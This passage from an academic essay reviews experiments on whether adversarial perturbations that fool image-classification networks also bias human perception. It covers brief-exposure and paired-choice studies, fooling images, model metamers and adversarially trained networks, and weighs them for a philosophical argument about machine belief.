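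Much of the effect depended on the short exposure. Four of the six people who briefly saw one perturbed image of a spider called it a snake, as did one of the four who briefly saw the original. None of the 13 people who could look at the perturbed image for longer called it a snake. In slides from September 2018, Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing, and that people are much more robust than networks even when they see an image only briefly. An early version of their paper had the bolder title *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, without the words "Time-Limited".

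The parity argument has trouble here because the participant's mistake is easy to understand. She saw the picture for a sixteenth of a second, something in it suggested a snake, and she called the spider a snake. She would correct herself if she looked again. The panda case is stranger because the network had the whole picture and no time limit.

### Taking away the time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report five main experiments, the first of which is the 2018 experiment. It has the same 38 participants, exposure times and perturbation size, and they credit it to Elsayed and colleagues in a note on their data, so it is not a replication. All seven people who wrote the 2018 paper also co-wrote the 2023 one, which has eleven authors, so the new experiments do not come from an independent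 team.

According to the newer analysis of the 2018 effect, people's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (95 per cent confidence interval). For the two networks in the table, the corresponding differences ranged from 57 to 88 points.

Veerabadran and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in that experiment. Because participants had only two answers to choose from, more errors might just mean that the dogs had become poor examples of dogs, although the trials with two wrong answers partly addressed this concern. The maximum change of 32 levels is also larger than researchers normally use against networks, and perturbations that large may hide important parts of the picture. When about 50 other people did the cat and dog task with no time limit, they still got 13.5 per cent of the perturbed images wrong, compared with 8.9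 per cent of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore accept that hiding parts of the picture may explain some of the original effect. The result is also in some tension with the earlier claim that the effect mostly disappears when people have time.

In the new experiments, participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The copies stayed on the screen until the participant chose. This design was another way to stop people from answering based on what a picture plainly shows. If both copies show the same omelette, the omelette can't favour either answer, so any preference must come from the perturbations.

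The maximum change was now 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The researchers computed the perturbations on six networks and designed them to still work after rotation, shifting and rescaling, because participants were online and used different screens. They kept the simulated retina but found no clear sign that it strengthened the effect. Each person judged 104 pairs. Eight of these had an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who got one of the eight wrong (two in Experiment 4).

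In Experiment 2 the photograph already showed the thing people were asked about. One copy of a cat photograph, for example, had a perturbation that raised the networks' confidence in "cat", and the other had one that lowered it. This makes "Which looks more cat-like?" a sensible question. But raising the score might sharpen the picture and lowering it might blur it, in which case people would be choosing the clearer photograph.

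Experiment 3 removed that difference by using one perturbation for both copies. The photograph showed something other than a cat. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored from left to right. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But two perturbations with the same statistics can still differ in how visible they are on the picture, and a participant who can't tell which copy looks more like a cat might choose the one that looks more distorted. In a separate test, people found the copies with the unmirrored perturbation more distorted, but the researchers found that perceived distortion did not account for the choices in Experiment 3.

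Experiment 4 addresses the same worry more neatly. One copy of the image was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards another class, such as "truck". In some blocks of trials participants were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A participant who always chose the sharper copy, or the more damaged one, would be right on one question and wrong on the other, averaging 50 per cent. To do better, she had to respond to the class named in the question.

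The remaining weakness is that the question was odd. People may have understood it in different ways when neither picture looked anything like a cat. Confusion alone would pull the results towards 50 per cent, but a shared strategy might not. The researchers told participants to use their own perceptual judgement, but also that their answers would be compared with a machine's, which might have encouraged some of them to guess the machine's answer.

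Experiment 5 compared two kinds of network. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image and combine the results into larger patterns, a design inspired by the visual systems of primates. Self-attention networks cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other, a design with no such biological inspiration. Both copies in a pair were now perturbed towards the same wrong category, one using a convolutional network and the other a self-attention network, with a maximum change of 16 levels.

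| Experiment | The two copies | Participants | How often people chose the first copy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Photo of a cat: towards "cat" v. away from "cat" | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | Other photo: towards "cat" v. same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| 4 | Other photo: towards the category asked about v. towards another | 389 | 55–57% |
| 5 | Other photo: towards "cat" from self-attention v. convolutional networks | 396 | 60–63% |

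Cats are only an example here, as the experiments used several categories, including dogs, birds and bottles. The results for Experiments 2 to 4 are averages over the four perturbation sizes. In all three, people favoured the targeted copy for every category, and the preference grew with the size of the perturbation.

Both copies in Experiment 5 had the same target category, so the higher figure shows only which kind people preferred, not that those images fooled people more. A likely reason for the preference is that the self-attention perturbations contained more edges and tended to follow the contours of the picture. People's choices correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength, while the two kinds of image did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast. In a version of Experiment 4 that tested each kind separately, people chose the targeted copy 52.5 per cent of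 the time with self-attention networks and 51.5 per cent with convolutional ones. Both figures were reliably above 50 per cent, but they did not differ reliably from each other.

These experiments show that a computed perturbation can influence people even without a time limit. Its influence depends on whether the plain content of the picture can settle the answer. A short exposure makes that content harder to use, and the content is irrelevant when people choose between two matching copies of a picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed images, the content could still settle the answer, and people made relatively few errors even with a maximum change of 16 levels.

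### What 52 per cent means

People in Experiment 4 chose the targeted copy on 52 per cent of trials when the perturbation was smallest, at 2 levels out of 255. Veerabadran and colleagues gave a comparable choice to a network they had not used to make the images, and it favoured the targeted answer 85.3 per cent of the time.

Over 1,000 trials, guessing would produce about 500 targeted answers, people would produce 520 and the network 853. The perturbation would therefore add 20 targeted answers from people and 353 from the network. 1,000 trials are too few to establish an excess of 20, since 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give 520 or more heads about one time in nine.

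The experiment was large enough to detect the effect. Each of the 389 participants judged 96 pairs, excluding attention checks. If the four sizes came up equally often, participants made about 9,300 choices at the smallest size. Guessing would match the target on half of these, with a standard deviation of about 48, and 52 per cent is about 187 more than half. This calculation treats every choice as independent, which is not quite right. The researchers' test compared the averages of individual participants and gave p = 0.002 after a correction for testing several sizes. Experiments 2 and 3 also found reliable effects at 2 levels, so the influence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

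But we can infer almost nothing about a single judgement from the average. To produce an average of 52 per cent, the perturbation might decide 40 of every 1,000 choices while people guess the other 960 and match the target in 480 of them by luck. Only 40 of the 520 matching answers, or one in 13, would then be due to the perturbation, and nobody could say which ones. Alternatively, every choice might be a guess that the perturbation makes very slightly more likely to match the target. A few unusually effective images could also raise the average, though Veerabadran and colleagues looked for such outliers in Experiment 4 and found little sign of them.

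They also checked whether the images that most influenced people were the ones that most influenced a network not used in the attack. The correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. With about 1,500 images in each experiment, these are clearly above zero, but they are so weak that an image's effect on the network would help very little in predicting its effect on people.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a later summary of the work, that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and that people still saw the original object clearly. They suggest that someone may see a vase of flowers while some of their brain activity hints at a cat. Psychologists have long known that people's choices can reflect signals too weak for them to notice.

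This makes the result hard to use as support for the premise that designed inputs can make people's behaviour unintelligible at the intentional level. A participant might see two vases that look identical and have to say which is more like a cat. She picks one because she wants to finish the task and sees no relevant difference, so her beliefs and desires explain her behaviour well. They don't explain why participants pick the targeted copy slightly more often than chance, but they leave that choice open, just as a shopper's beliefs and desires leave open which of two identical tins she takes. Nobody in the experiment had to believe that a vase was a cat. The panda case would have a human counterpart only if people looked at the vase and called it a cat.

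The result gives more support to the premise that human and network failures are of the same kind, because the perturbations push people and networks in the same direction. Even so, the two-copy task makes them look more alike than they are, because it removes people's main protection, their ability to see what the picture shows.

### Why people respond so much less

Participants who were not paying attention would answer at random and so lower the average. Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor, and arithmetic supports them. If attentive people followed the perturbation as often as the network did, participants would have to ignore the pictures on about 94 per cent of trials for the average to fall to 52 per cent. The attention checks make that very implausible.

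They give more weight to four differences between people and ordinary image classifiers. People learn from much richer experience than a collection of photographs. People also use vision for many purposes, while a classifier only assigns labels. People represent a scene as separate objects in three dimensions, which a typical classifier does implicitly at best. Finally, the visual cortex has dense feedback connections, while in most image networks signals only go forward.

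For each explanation, they cite work in which networks became harder to fool after researchers made them more like people in that respect, for instance by training them on more images or on several tasks at once. This makes the explanations reasonable, but the experiments on people did not test any of them. The 2018 study is relevant to feedback, because feedback takes time and people did better when they had more time. But extra time also lets people reconsider and look again at the doubtful part of the picture.

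The gap is also a flawed measure of human resistance. The network that scored 85.3 per cent was not used in the attack, but it was still an image classifier, and much more like the six attacked networks than a brain is. The gap therefore reflects both how easily computed perturbations mislead a system and how closely that system resembles the networks used to compute them. People may score 52 per cent because human vision is robust, or because nobody has computed a perturbation for human vision. The conditional version of the parity argument requires the second explanation to be at least partly true, and these experiments don't establish whether it is.

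Veerabadran and colleagues think the perturbations affect people because people and networks are both sensitive to "subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images". Simple statistics describe pixels one at a time or in pairs, such as average brightness or how similar neighbouring pixels tend to be. Higher-order statistics describe how larger groups of pixels vary together, as they do along the edge of an ear or in the texture of fur. The main evidence is that perturbations from both convolutional and self-attention networks influenced people. If the influence came from the resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex, perturbations from self-attention networks should have influenced people less, but if anything they influenced them more. The common factor may therefore be patterns in photographs that any system will pick up if it learns to recognise things well enough.

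This fits the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain patterns that do correlate with the target label. The new experiments suggest that people may respond weakly to some of these patterns without noticing them. If so, the same patterns cause both the network's answer and people's slight bias toward the target label, and the main difference is that the faint pattern outweighs the obvious one in the network.

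A plainer explanation is that an attack on many networks at once adds a faint picture of the target to the image. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that a cat perturbed towards "dog" looked more dog-like to people as they added networks to the attack, and somewhat dog-like even at 8 levels. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging perturbations from several networks brings out shapes that people can recognise, such as a frog. People who choose the copy with a faint frog in it are using ordinary evidence. With larger changes, critics can object that the image has become a picture of something else. The edge results from Experiment 5 are some evidence for the faint-picture explanation. It is less convincing at 2 levels, where any such picture would be extremely faint, but the effect there is also extremely small.

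### Other teams' results

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a repeat of either the brief-viewing experiment or the paired ones. The closest to a contrary result comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that small perturbations from ordinary networks left people's category reports highly stable. This does not contradict Veerabadran and colleagues, who also found that people seldom mislabelled single images. People forced to choose between near-identical copies could favour one by two points without labelling either differently.

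*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found a much larger effect without brief exposures. Three people labelled 2,629 pictures, each 32 pixels wide, that had been changed by up to 8 levels to fool an adversarially trained network. Their accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. But all three were on the research team, and they saw only pictures on which the attack had fooled the network.

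A recent study puts limits on the idea of a shared sensitivity. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four adversarially trained networks labelled differently. One network might be confident that a picture showed a lion and the other that it showed a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each network matched the participants' choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 per cent), while a participant's choice matched the majority view of the others about 86 per cent of the time.

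The four networks' average agreement with people had to be 50 per cent, because whenever two networks gave opposite answers and a person had to choose between them, the person agreed with exactly one. The result shows only that none of the four was much more human-like than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. These networks therefore share something with human vision, but on pictures designed to be difficult, their answers predict a person's answer considerably less well than another person's answers do.

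## Guessing a network's answer and being fooled by an image

A parent can often predict that a toddler will call a fox "doggy" without personally mistaking the fox for a dog. Someone who knows that a network has mislabelled a picture may likewise guess which label it gave and still recognise what the picture shows. The parity argument depends on people making the mistake themselves, because its first premise is about what designed inputs can do to people.

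The opposing argument assumes that fooled networks give answers that are unintelligible at the intentional level. If ordinary people can guess what a network will call an image just by looking at it, the answer can't be completely senseless. But how they guess matters, because predicting an error from the design stance does not make it more reasonable. The answer becomes intelligible only if people can see something in the image that would lead a sensible agent to give it.

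### Asking people to think like a machine

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight online experiments with 1,800 people. In seven of them, they told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess its answer.

Five of the experiments used fooling images, patterns that seem meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Nguyen and colleagues had made them in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies images at random and keeps the versions the network labels most confidently. Some are regular patterns, such as a round golden blob that the network labeled a bagel, and others look like television static. The other experiments used perturbed images: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer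 models of objects, such as an orange with an altered surface. None of these attacks accounted for human vision, whereas Elsayed and colleagues had put a simulated retina in front of their networks.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. This share was between 81 and 98 per cent, a figure that is easy to misread. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, examined the scoring in the two experiments that offered 48 labels for each of 48 images. Someone guessing at random would match the network about once, so participants with two or more matches counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those with exactly one. By this measure, 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants matched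 it on half or more of the images.

The table gives the average agreement, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the data that Zhou and Firestone had made public.

| Images | What participants chose between | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | Network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Regular patterns | Network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
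| Regular patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10% | 2% |
| Regular patterns | 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 10% | 2% |
| Static | Eight images, to match one label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | The nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label and a random one | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Network's label and a random one | 60% | 50% |

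People did better than chance in every row. The "What is this?" experiment matters most here because its participants weren't asked to guess a machine's answer, yet they agreed with the network as often as those who were. So people probably weren't relying on a theory about machines. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reanalyzed the same data, suggests that participants in all the tasks may have been saying what the images looked like. If so, the instruction to think like a machine had no effect, but the case that the network's answers are intelligible is stronger. A golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so an agent that had to pick one would have a reason to say "bagel".

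Choosing the same label as the network doesn't mean that a person was fooled by the image. Even the participants asked "What is this?" had to say which label they would pick if they had to pick one. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people truly recognised most of the images. Like Buckner, they distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing, a difference that a classifier cannot express.

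The perturbed images are even weaker evidence that people were fooled. In the digit experiment, participants had to name a digit other than the one they plainly saw, and according to the blog post, they tended to answer "8" whatever the network's answer was. The noisy patches were easier to interpret because some contained what looked like a tiny picture of the target, such as a milk can. Someone who notices a small milk can in the corner of a photograph of a train is not mistaken about what the image shows.

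### Agreement from colour alone

One of the regular patterns contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled the pattern "volcano" with more than 99 per cent confidence. A participant who could tell only that the image was orange would choose "volcano" from the list "volcano, penguin, soccer ball, computer keyboard", and so appear to agree with the network. If the list were "volcano, lighter, missile, table lamp", the colour would fit every label and she would have to guess. Her chance of agreeing with the network would fall from 100 to 25 per cent, although she would see the same thing in the image.

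A simple calculation extends this to many images. Suppose that colour always fits the network's label, rules out each wrong label half the time, and leaves the participant to guess among the rest. With three wrong labels drawn at random, the chances that none, one, two or three of them survive are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so her expected agreement is:

(1/8 × 1) + (3/8 × 1/2) + (3/8 × 1/3) + (1/8 × 1/4) ≈ 47%

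Dujmović and colleagues ran this comparison with ten of the patterns and 200 people. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image, as in the list with the lighter and the lamp, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The colour rule predicts 47 per cent agreement with the random labels and 25 per cent with the chosen ones.

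The same rule gives 75 per cent accuracy for a choice between two labels, close to the 74 per cent that Zhou and Firestone found. For the list of 48 labels, it gives only about 4 per cent, whereas people scored 10 per cent. Some images must have offered clues beyond colour, and Dujmović and colleagues found that a few did. For example, the pattern that the network called a chain-link fence looks like one. But for 21 of the 48 patterns, people did no better than guessing. If everyone recognised three patterns and used the colour rule on the other 45, the average would be about 10 per cent.

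The choice of image made as much difference as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five images for each label, and the network labelled all five with similar confidence. For ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick the images that looked most and least like the labelled object. They then showed new participants either the best set or the worst. Agreement was well above 25 per cent for the best images and reliably below it for the worst. For "tile roof", agreement was 75 per cent with one image and about 17 per cent with another. Agreement on a single picture of a roof therefore doesn't show that people and the network share an idea of what roofs look like.

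Some methods of attack produced no agreement between people and networks. For one experiment, Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient, as in the attacks on photographs, until a network gave the target label with more than 99 per cent confidence. Participants saw three of the resulting images, which looked like television static, along with photographs of the target object, and had to say which image contained it. They were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and did not do reliably better on any single image.

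Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will tend to see the resemblance if an attack makes visible changes and transfers well between networks. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled in the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the wrong labels were random, but less often than chance when the wrong labels were good competitors. So the images resembled their targets a little, but resembled other things at least as much.

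### The exchange in eLife

The journal eLife published the reviews of the critical paper with the authors' replies. Firestone, one of the reviewers, complained that the critics had attacked a claim he never made. Nguyen and colleagues had described fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and Firestone and Zhou had set out to show that, as a rule, they were not. Firestone compared this to testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95 per cent of dieters lose some weight, the diet has some effect, however little each loses.

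Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's team had said only that it is possible to produce unrecognisable images, which remains true. They also pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had gone beyond the modest claim when they wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement" and of people appreciating "deeper features" in the images. Firestone's analogy is sound for the question he says he was asking. But whether a network's answer is intelligible depends on how well the label fits the image, and a count of the people who did slightly better than guessing can't measure that fit.

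His objection to the competing labels is stronger. The experimenters are human too, so they naturally picked labels that would appeal to other people. If people choose "volcano" about a quarter of the time from such a list, they find it roughly as good as three labels picked to fit, which makes it one of several sensible answers. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged this danger and rested their case on the narrower point that people can't identify a single category from these images, while the network chose one with 99 per cent confidence even though the competing labels were available to it.

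Zhou and Firestone partly address the question of confidence by suggesting that softmax, the formula a network uses to turn its scores into probabilities, could also turn people's votes into high confidence. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. It could produce high confidence from votes, but the result depends on whether they are entered as counts or proportions. If 60 people vote for "volcano" and 40 for "lighter", softmax gives "volcano" almost 100 per cent when applied to the counts, but 55 per cent when applied to the proportions 0.6 and 0.4. This is a good reason not to read a network's 99 per cent as conviction, but it isn't evidence that people would be equally sure.

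One dispute concerned a single image with a red patch in the middle, which the network had labelled a "lesser panda". Few participants agreed. Firestone predicted that they would have if the list of labels had used the animal's more familiar name, "red panda". Dujmović and colleagues replied, rightly, it seems, that this result would only confirm that people guess from colour.

Firestone accepted that people performed at chance on the static images made by following the gradient. He suggested that human eyes may be too coarse to pick up the relevant detail. He and Zhou had said the same about the panda. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even in a forced choice, and noted that such perturbations are often too small to change any pixel as a monitor displays it. Dujmović and colleagues thought that limited eyesight could not be the main explanation, because a single algorithm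 had produced both the best and the worst images for each label, and it would be odd if the network had used invisible detail only in the worst ones. Other attacks succeed by changing an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. Even if limited eyesight explains the panda case, a person looking at the picture still has no way to make sense of the label "gibbon".

### Images that a network treats as the same

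Researchers can also look for very different images that a network treats alike. Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look identical, as two different mixtures of light can look the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They gave a network a photograph and recorded the activations at one stage, which are the numbers that the units there produce. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Later stages receive only those numbers, so they respond as they did to the photograph, and the network gives the same label.

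Metamers made from early stages still looked like the original photographs, but those made from late stages often looked like noise. In each experiment, Feather and colleagues had about 20 people sort the images into 16 categories. People did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages of ten standard networks. Results were similar for networks trained to recognise speech. People couldn't make out the word in a clip that the network treated as equivalent to clear speech.

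Metamers reverse the usual adversarial example, because the picture changes beyond recognition while the network's answer stays the same. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from the late stages of a network were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that resisted adversarial perturbations equally well, and one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

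This is a bigger problem for an interpretationist than a fooling image that vaguely resembles a bagel. If a network responds to noise exactly as it responds to a cat, no belief about what is in the picture makes sense of both responses. Someone who shares Fodor's view could say that the noise merely triggered the state that cats normally trigger, and that this state might still be a belief.

People have metamers too, but the familiar ones lead to much smaller mistakes. Someone who can't tell two yellows apart is wrong, at most, about which wavelengths are present, not about whether she is looking at noise or a cat.

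In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) took the unit in a network that responds to one category, such as "cup", and searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while changing that unit's response as little as possible. They measured the difference either in pixels or at a middle or deep stage of the network. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while doing so at a middle stage changed texture and colour, and at a deep stage changed things like viewpoint. The match was looser than in a metamer, and in one set of tests the unit's response fell by about a third on average. The images came from a generator trained on natural pictures, so they could not turn into pure noise.

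Twenty-five people sorted these images into 12 categories. They recognised the images from an adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard one at every depth where the researchers measured the difference. The gap narrowed with depth, because people did best with pixel differences and worse with deeper ones for the adversarially trained network, while the trend was reversed for the standard network. Training against small pixel changes seems to have made the network more human in what it ignores about a picture's surface than in what it treats as another view of the same object. This may depend on the type of training, since that network was trained on perturbations limited by total change. When Tausani and colleagues used a network trained under a cap on the maximum change, other networks recognised its images about as well, or better, as depth increased. They didn't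 report testing those images on people.

### What each side can take from this

Critics of machine belief lose some of their most striking examples, because many fooling images look at least somewhat like what the network called them. "Bagel" or "volcano" is then a sensible answer for an agent that has to choose a label, even if the network's confidence is not. The critics still have the gradient-made static, the panda and the late-stage metamers, where nobody has shown that people can see why a network answers as it does.

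People's ability to guess a network's answer helps to defend networks, but the same image can't also supply the human failure that the parity argument needs. If a pattern looks enough like a bagel that people choose that label when they have to pick one, then "bagel" is an intelligible answer from both people and the network, and neither has shown the vulnerability in question. Where the network's answer was unintelligible, as with the gradient-made static, people guessed at random. The small biases that perturbations produce in people's own choices are weak evidence of a shared vulnerability, but they are better evidence than these guesses, because the researchers asked those participants for their own judgement and not the network's.

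A finding about the networks themselves supports the parity argument more strongly. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks, which generally failed to recognise the late-stage ones from standard networks. How well other networks recognised a set of metamers also closely predicted how well people did. Much of the strangeness is therefore specific to the individual network rather than a general difference between machines and people. Reznik and colleagues similarly found that the 17 networks not used to make their pictures agreed with one another 67.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people.

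An attack on one network mainly exposes that network's quirks, so other networks and people look sensible by comparison. Reznik and colleagues' four original networks did no better than chance on images that targeted them, but they matched people 65 to 72 per cent of the time on images that targeted two of the other networks. People have only ever seen images made to target another system. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that brains may have their own peculiar vulnerabilities, which stay hidden because experimenters can't easily target an individual observer.

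Feather and colleagues consider this possibility for metamers and doubt it. Changes in training and design made their networks less idiosyncratic, so a system that recognises things need not have such quirks to the same degree. But the changes did not remove the quirks entirely, and improving a network gives only indirect evidence about what evolution and experience have done for people. Both findings leave the conditional version of the parity argument open, but neither supports the actual version, which requires a person who looks at the static and sees a robin.

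## Larger shifts from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations computed on ordinary networks have little effect on people who have time to look, but those computed on networks trained to resist adversarial examples are much more effective. Researchers can use such a network to alter a photograph of a dog so that most people who see it report some other animal. If those people are making a mistake, this is the best evidence so far that designed inputs can mislead human observers on a large scale. But the altered photograph may look like the other animal, in which case their answer is reasonable.

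### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a network and adjusting its weights to withstand the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and L for the network's error. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the engineer's. In practice, the training program does the following for each small batch of images:

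1. It keeps the weights fixed and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the error.
2. If the perturbation now exceeds the cap ε, it trims the perturbation back to the cap.
3. It repeats these two steps, typically seven to ten times in all.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels.

The program then moves to the next batch and computes new perturbations, because changing the weights has also changed the gradient.

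The search isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked this by repeating it from 100,000 random starting points on the same image. The errors it reached were all similar, so any much worse perturbations are hard to find by following the gradient. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but their best network for CIFAR-10 still classified only 46 per cent of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

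Adversarial training also changes what the network relies on. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain this with artificial data in which every example has one of two labels. One strong feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, and many weak features each predict it barely better than chance.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.04 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. A single feature gives the right label about 51.6 per cent of the time. Averaging all of them cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and ordinary training will therefore use it. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 turns 0.04 into −0.04, and the average is then almost always wrong. The same shift can't reverse the strong feature,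 which is always +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training makes a simple classifier rely on the strong feature, which gives 95 per cent accuracy with or without an attack. The classifier therefore loses some accuracy on ordinary data.

### Why the perturbations look like something

An attack mostly changes whatever the network responds to most. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture of a cat by adding faint speckle or reshaping the ears, and an ordinary network responds five times as strongly to the speckle. The most effective small perturbation under a cap on total change alters each feature in proportion to the network's response to it, so 96 per cent of the squared change goes into speckle. If adversarial training reduces the response to speckle to a tenth of the response to the ears, 99 per cent of the squared change goes into the ears. A person would see noise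 in the first picture and differently shaped ears in the second.

Real networks behave much like this. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible parts of the picture. When the researchers used much larger perturbations than in training, the images often looked like examples of another class.

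Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect without adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by combining its answers over many noisy copies of an image.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a general explanation. Natural-looking pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and most small changes to a photograph take it outside that set. They proved that a network's gradient points mostly towards other natural-looking pictures if and only if the network is relatively insensitive to very small changes that leave the set. They also found that gradients are most meaningful at intermediate levels of robustness, presumably because too much robustness makes a network unresponsive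 to real features as well.

### Steering people among nine animals

Gaziv and colleagues used four ResNet50 networks to guide their perturbations. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with the total change capped at 1, 3 or 10, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Each photograph showed a dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. For each photograph, the researchers computed an untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each other category.

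The 119 participants worked online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200, without the masks that Elsayed and colleagues had used. Participants then chose among nine buttons, with no time limit. Some trials showed a blue circle or triangle instead of a photograph. The researchers used errors on these trials to estimate how often each person pressed buttons at random, and corrected the results for it.

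The network trained with a cap of 3, the middle level, produced the most effective perturbations, which fits what Srinivas and colleagues found about gradients. At a total change of 30, about 90 per cent of people's answers to the untargeted images no longer named the original animal. With targeted perturbations, about 60 per cent of answers named the chosen animal. Random guessing would give 11 per cent, which is a generous baseline because a person who recognised a dog would hardly ever press "crab". Targeted perturbations from the ordinary network had no such effect.

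To test whether any faint picture of the target would have the same effect, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a real photograph of the target animal, stopping at the same total change. Two photographs in the collection typically differ by about 130, so a change of 30 goes less than a quarter of the way between them. These blends did not lead people to the target. The computed perturbations must have been more effective because they concentrated the same amount of change on features that distinguish one animal from another.

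The method did not depend much on the starting picture. People chose the target 51 per cent of the time when the researchers started with photographs of the same kinds of animals from other sources, 55 per cent when they started with miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media, and 70 per cent when they started with random noise, which contains no competing animal. However, some of the images made from noise did not look convincing.

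In a follow-up, the effects stayed largely the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. This is an important difference from the 2018 experiment, where the effect mostly vanished when people could look for longer. 800 milliseconds is short, but it is long enough to recognise an ordinary photograph of a dog easily.

People were still harder to influence than networks. Gaziv and colleagues compared them with a second network that had the same design and training as the guide but different random starting weights. Like the participants, this network had not been the target of the attack. The perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the second network's. Some of that gap probably exists because the second network is much more similar to the guide than a human brain is.

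Participants also had to choose one of the nine animals. Someone who saw a dog with a few crab-like features could not say so, and someone who saw an unrecognisable creature had to guess. The 60 per cent figure is too high to come from guessing, but it doesn't measure how many people saw a convincing crab. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, a 2025 study that used human brain scans, reports that adversarially trained networks are also better models of the brain than ordinary ones.

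### Putting the perturbations on one scale

The studies measure perturbations differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. A total change can be converted into an average change per pixel value, in levels out of 255:

average change = 255 × total change / √n

Here n is the number of pixel values, and "average" means the root-mean-square change. The pictures in Gaziv and colleagues' study had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 150,528 and its square root is about 388. A total change of 30 therefore averages 255 × 30/388, or about 20 levels. A maximum change of 2 levels gives a total change of at most 388 × 2/255, or about 3.

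| Change | Average per value, in levels | Total change on a picture of this size |
|---|---|---|
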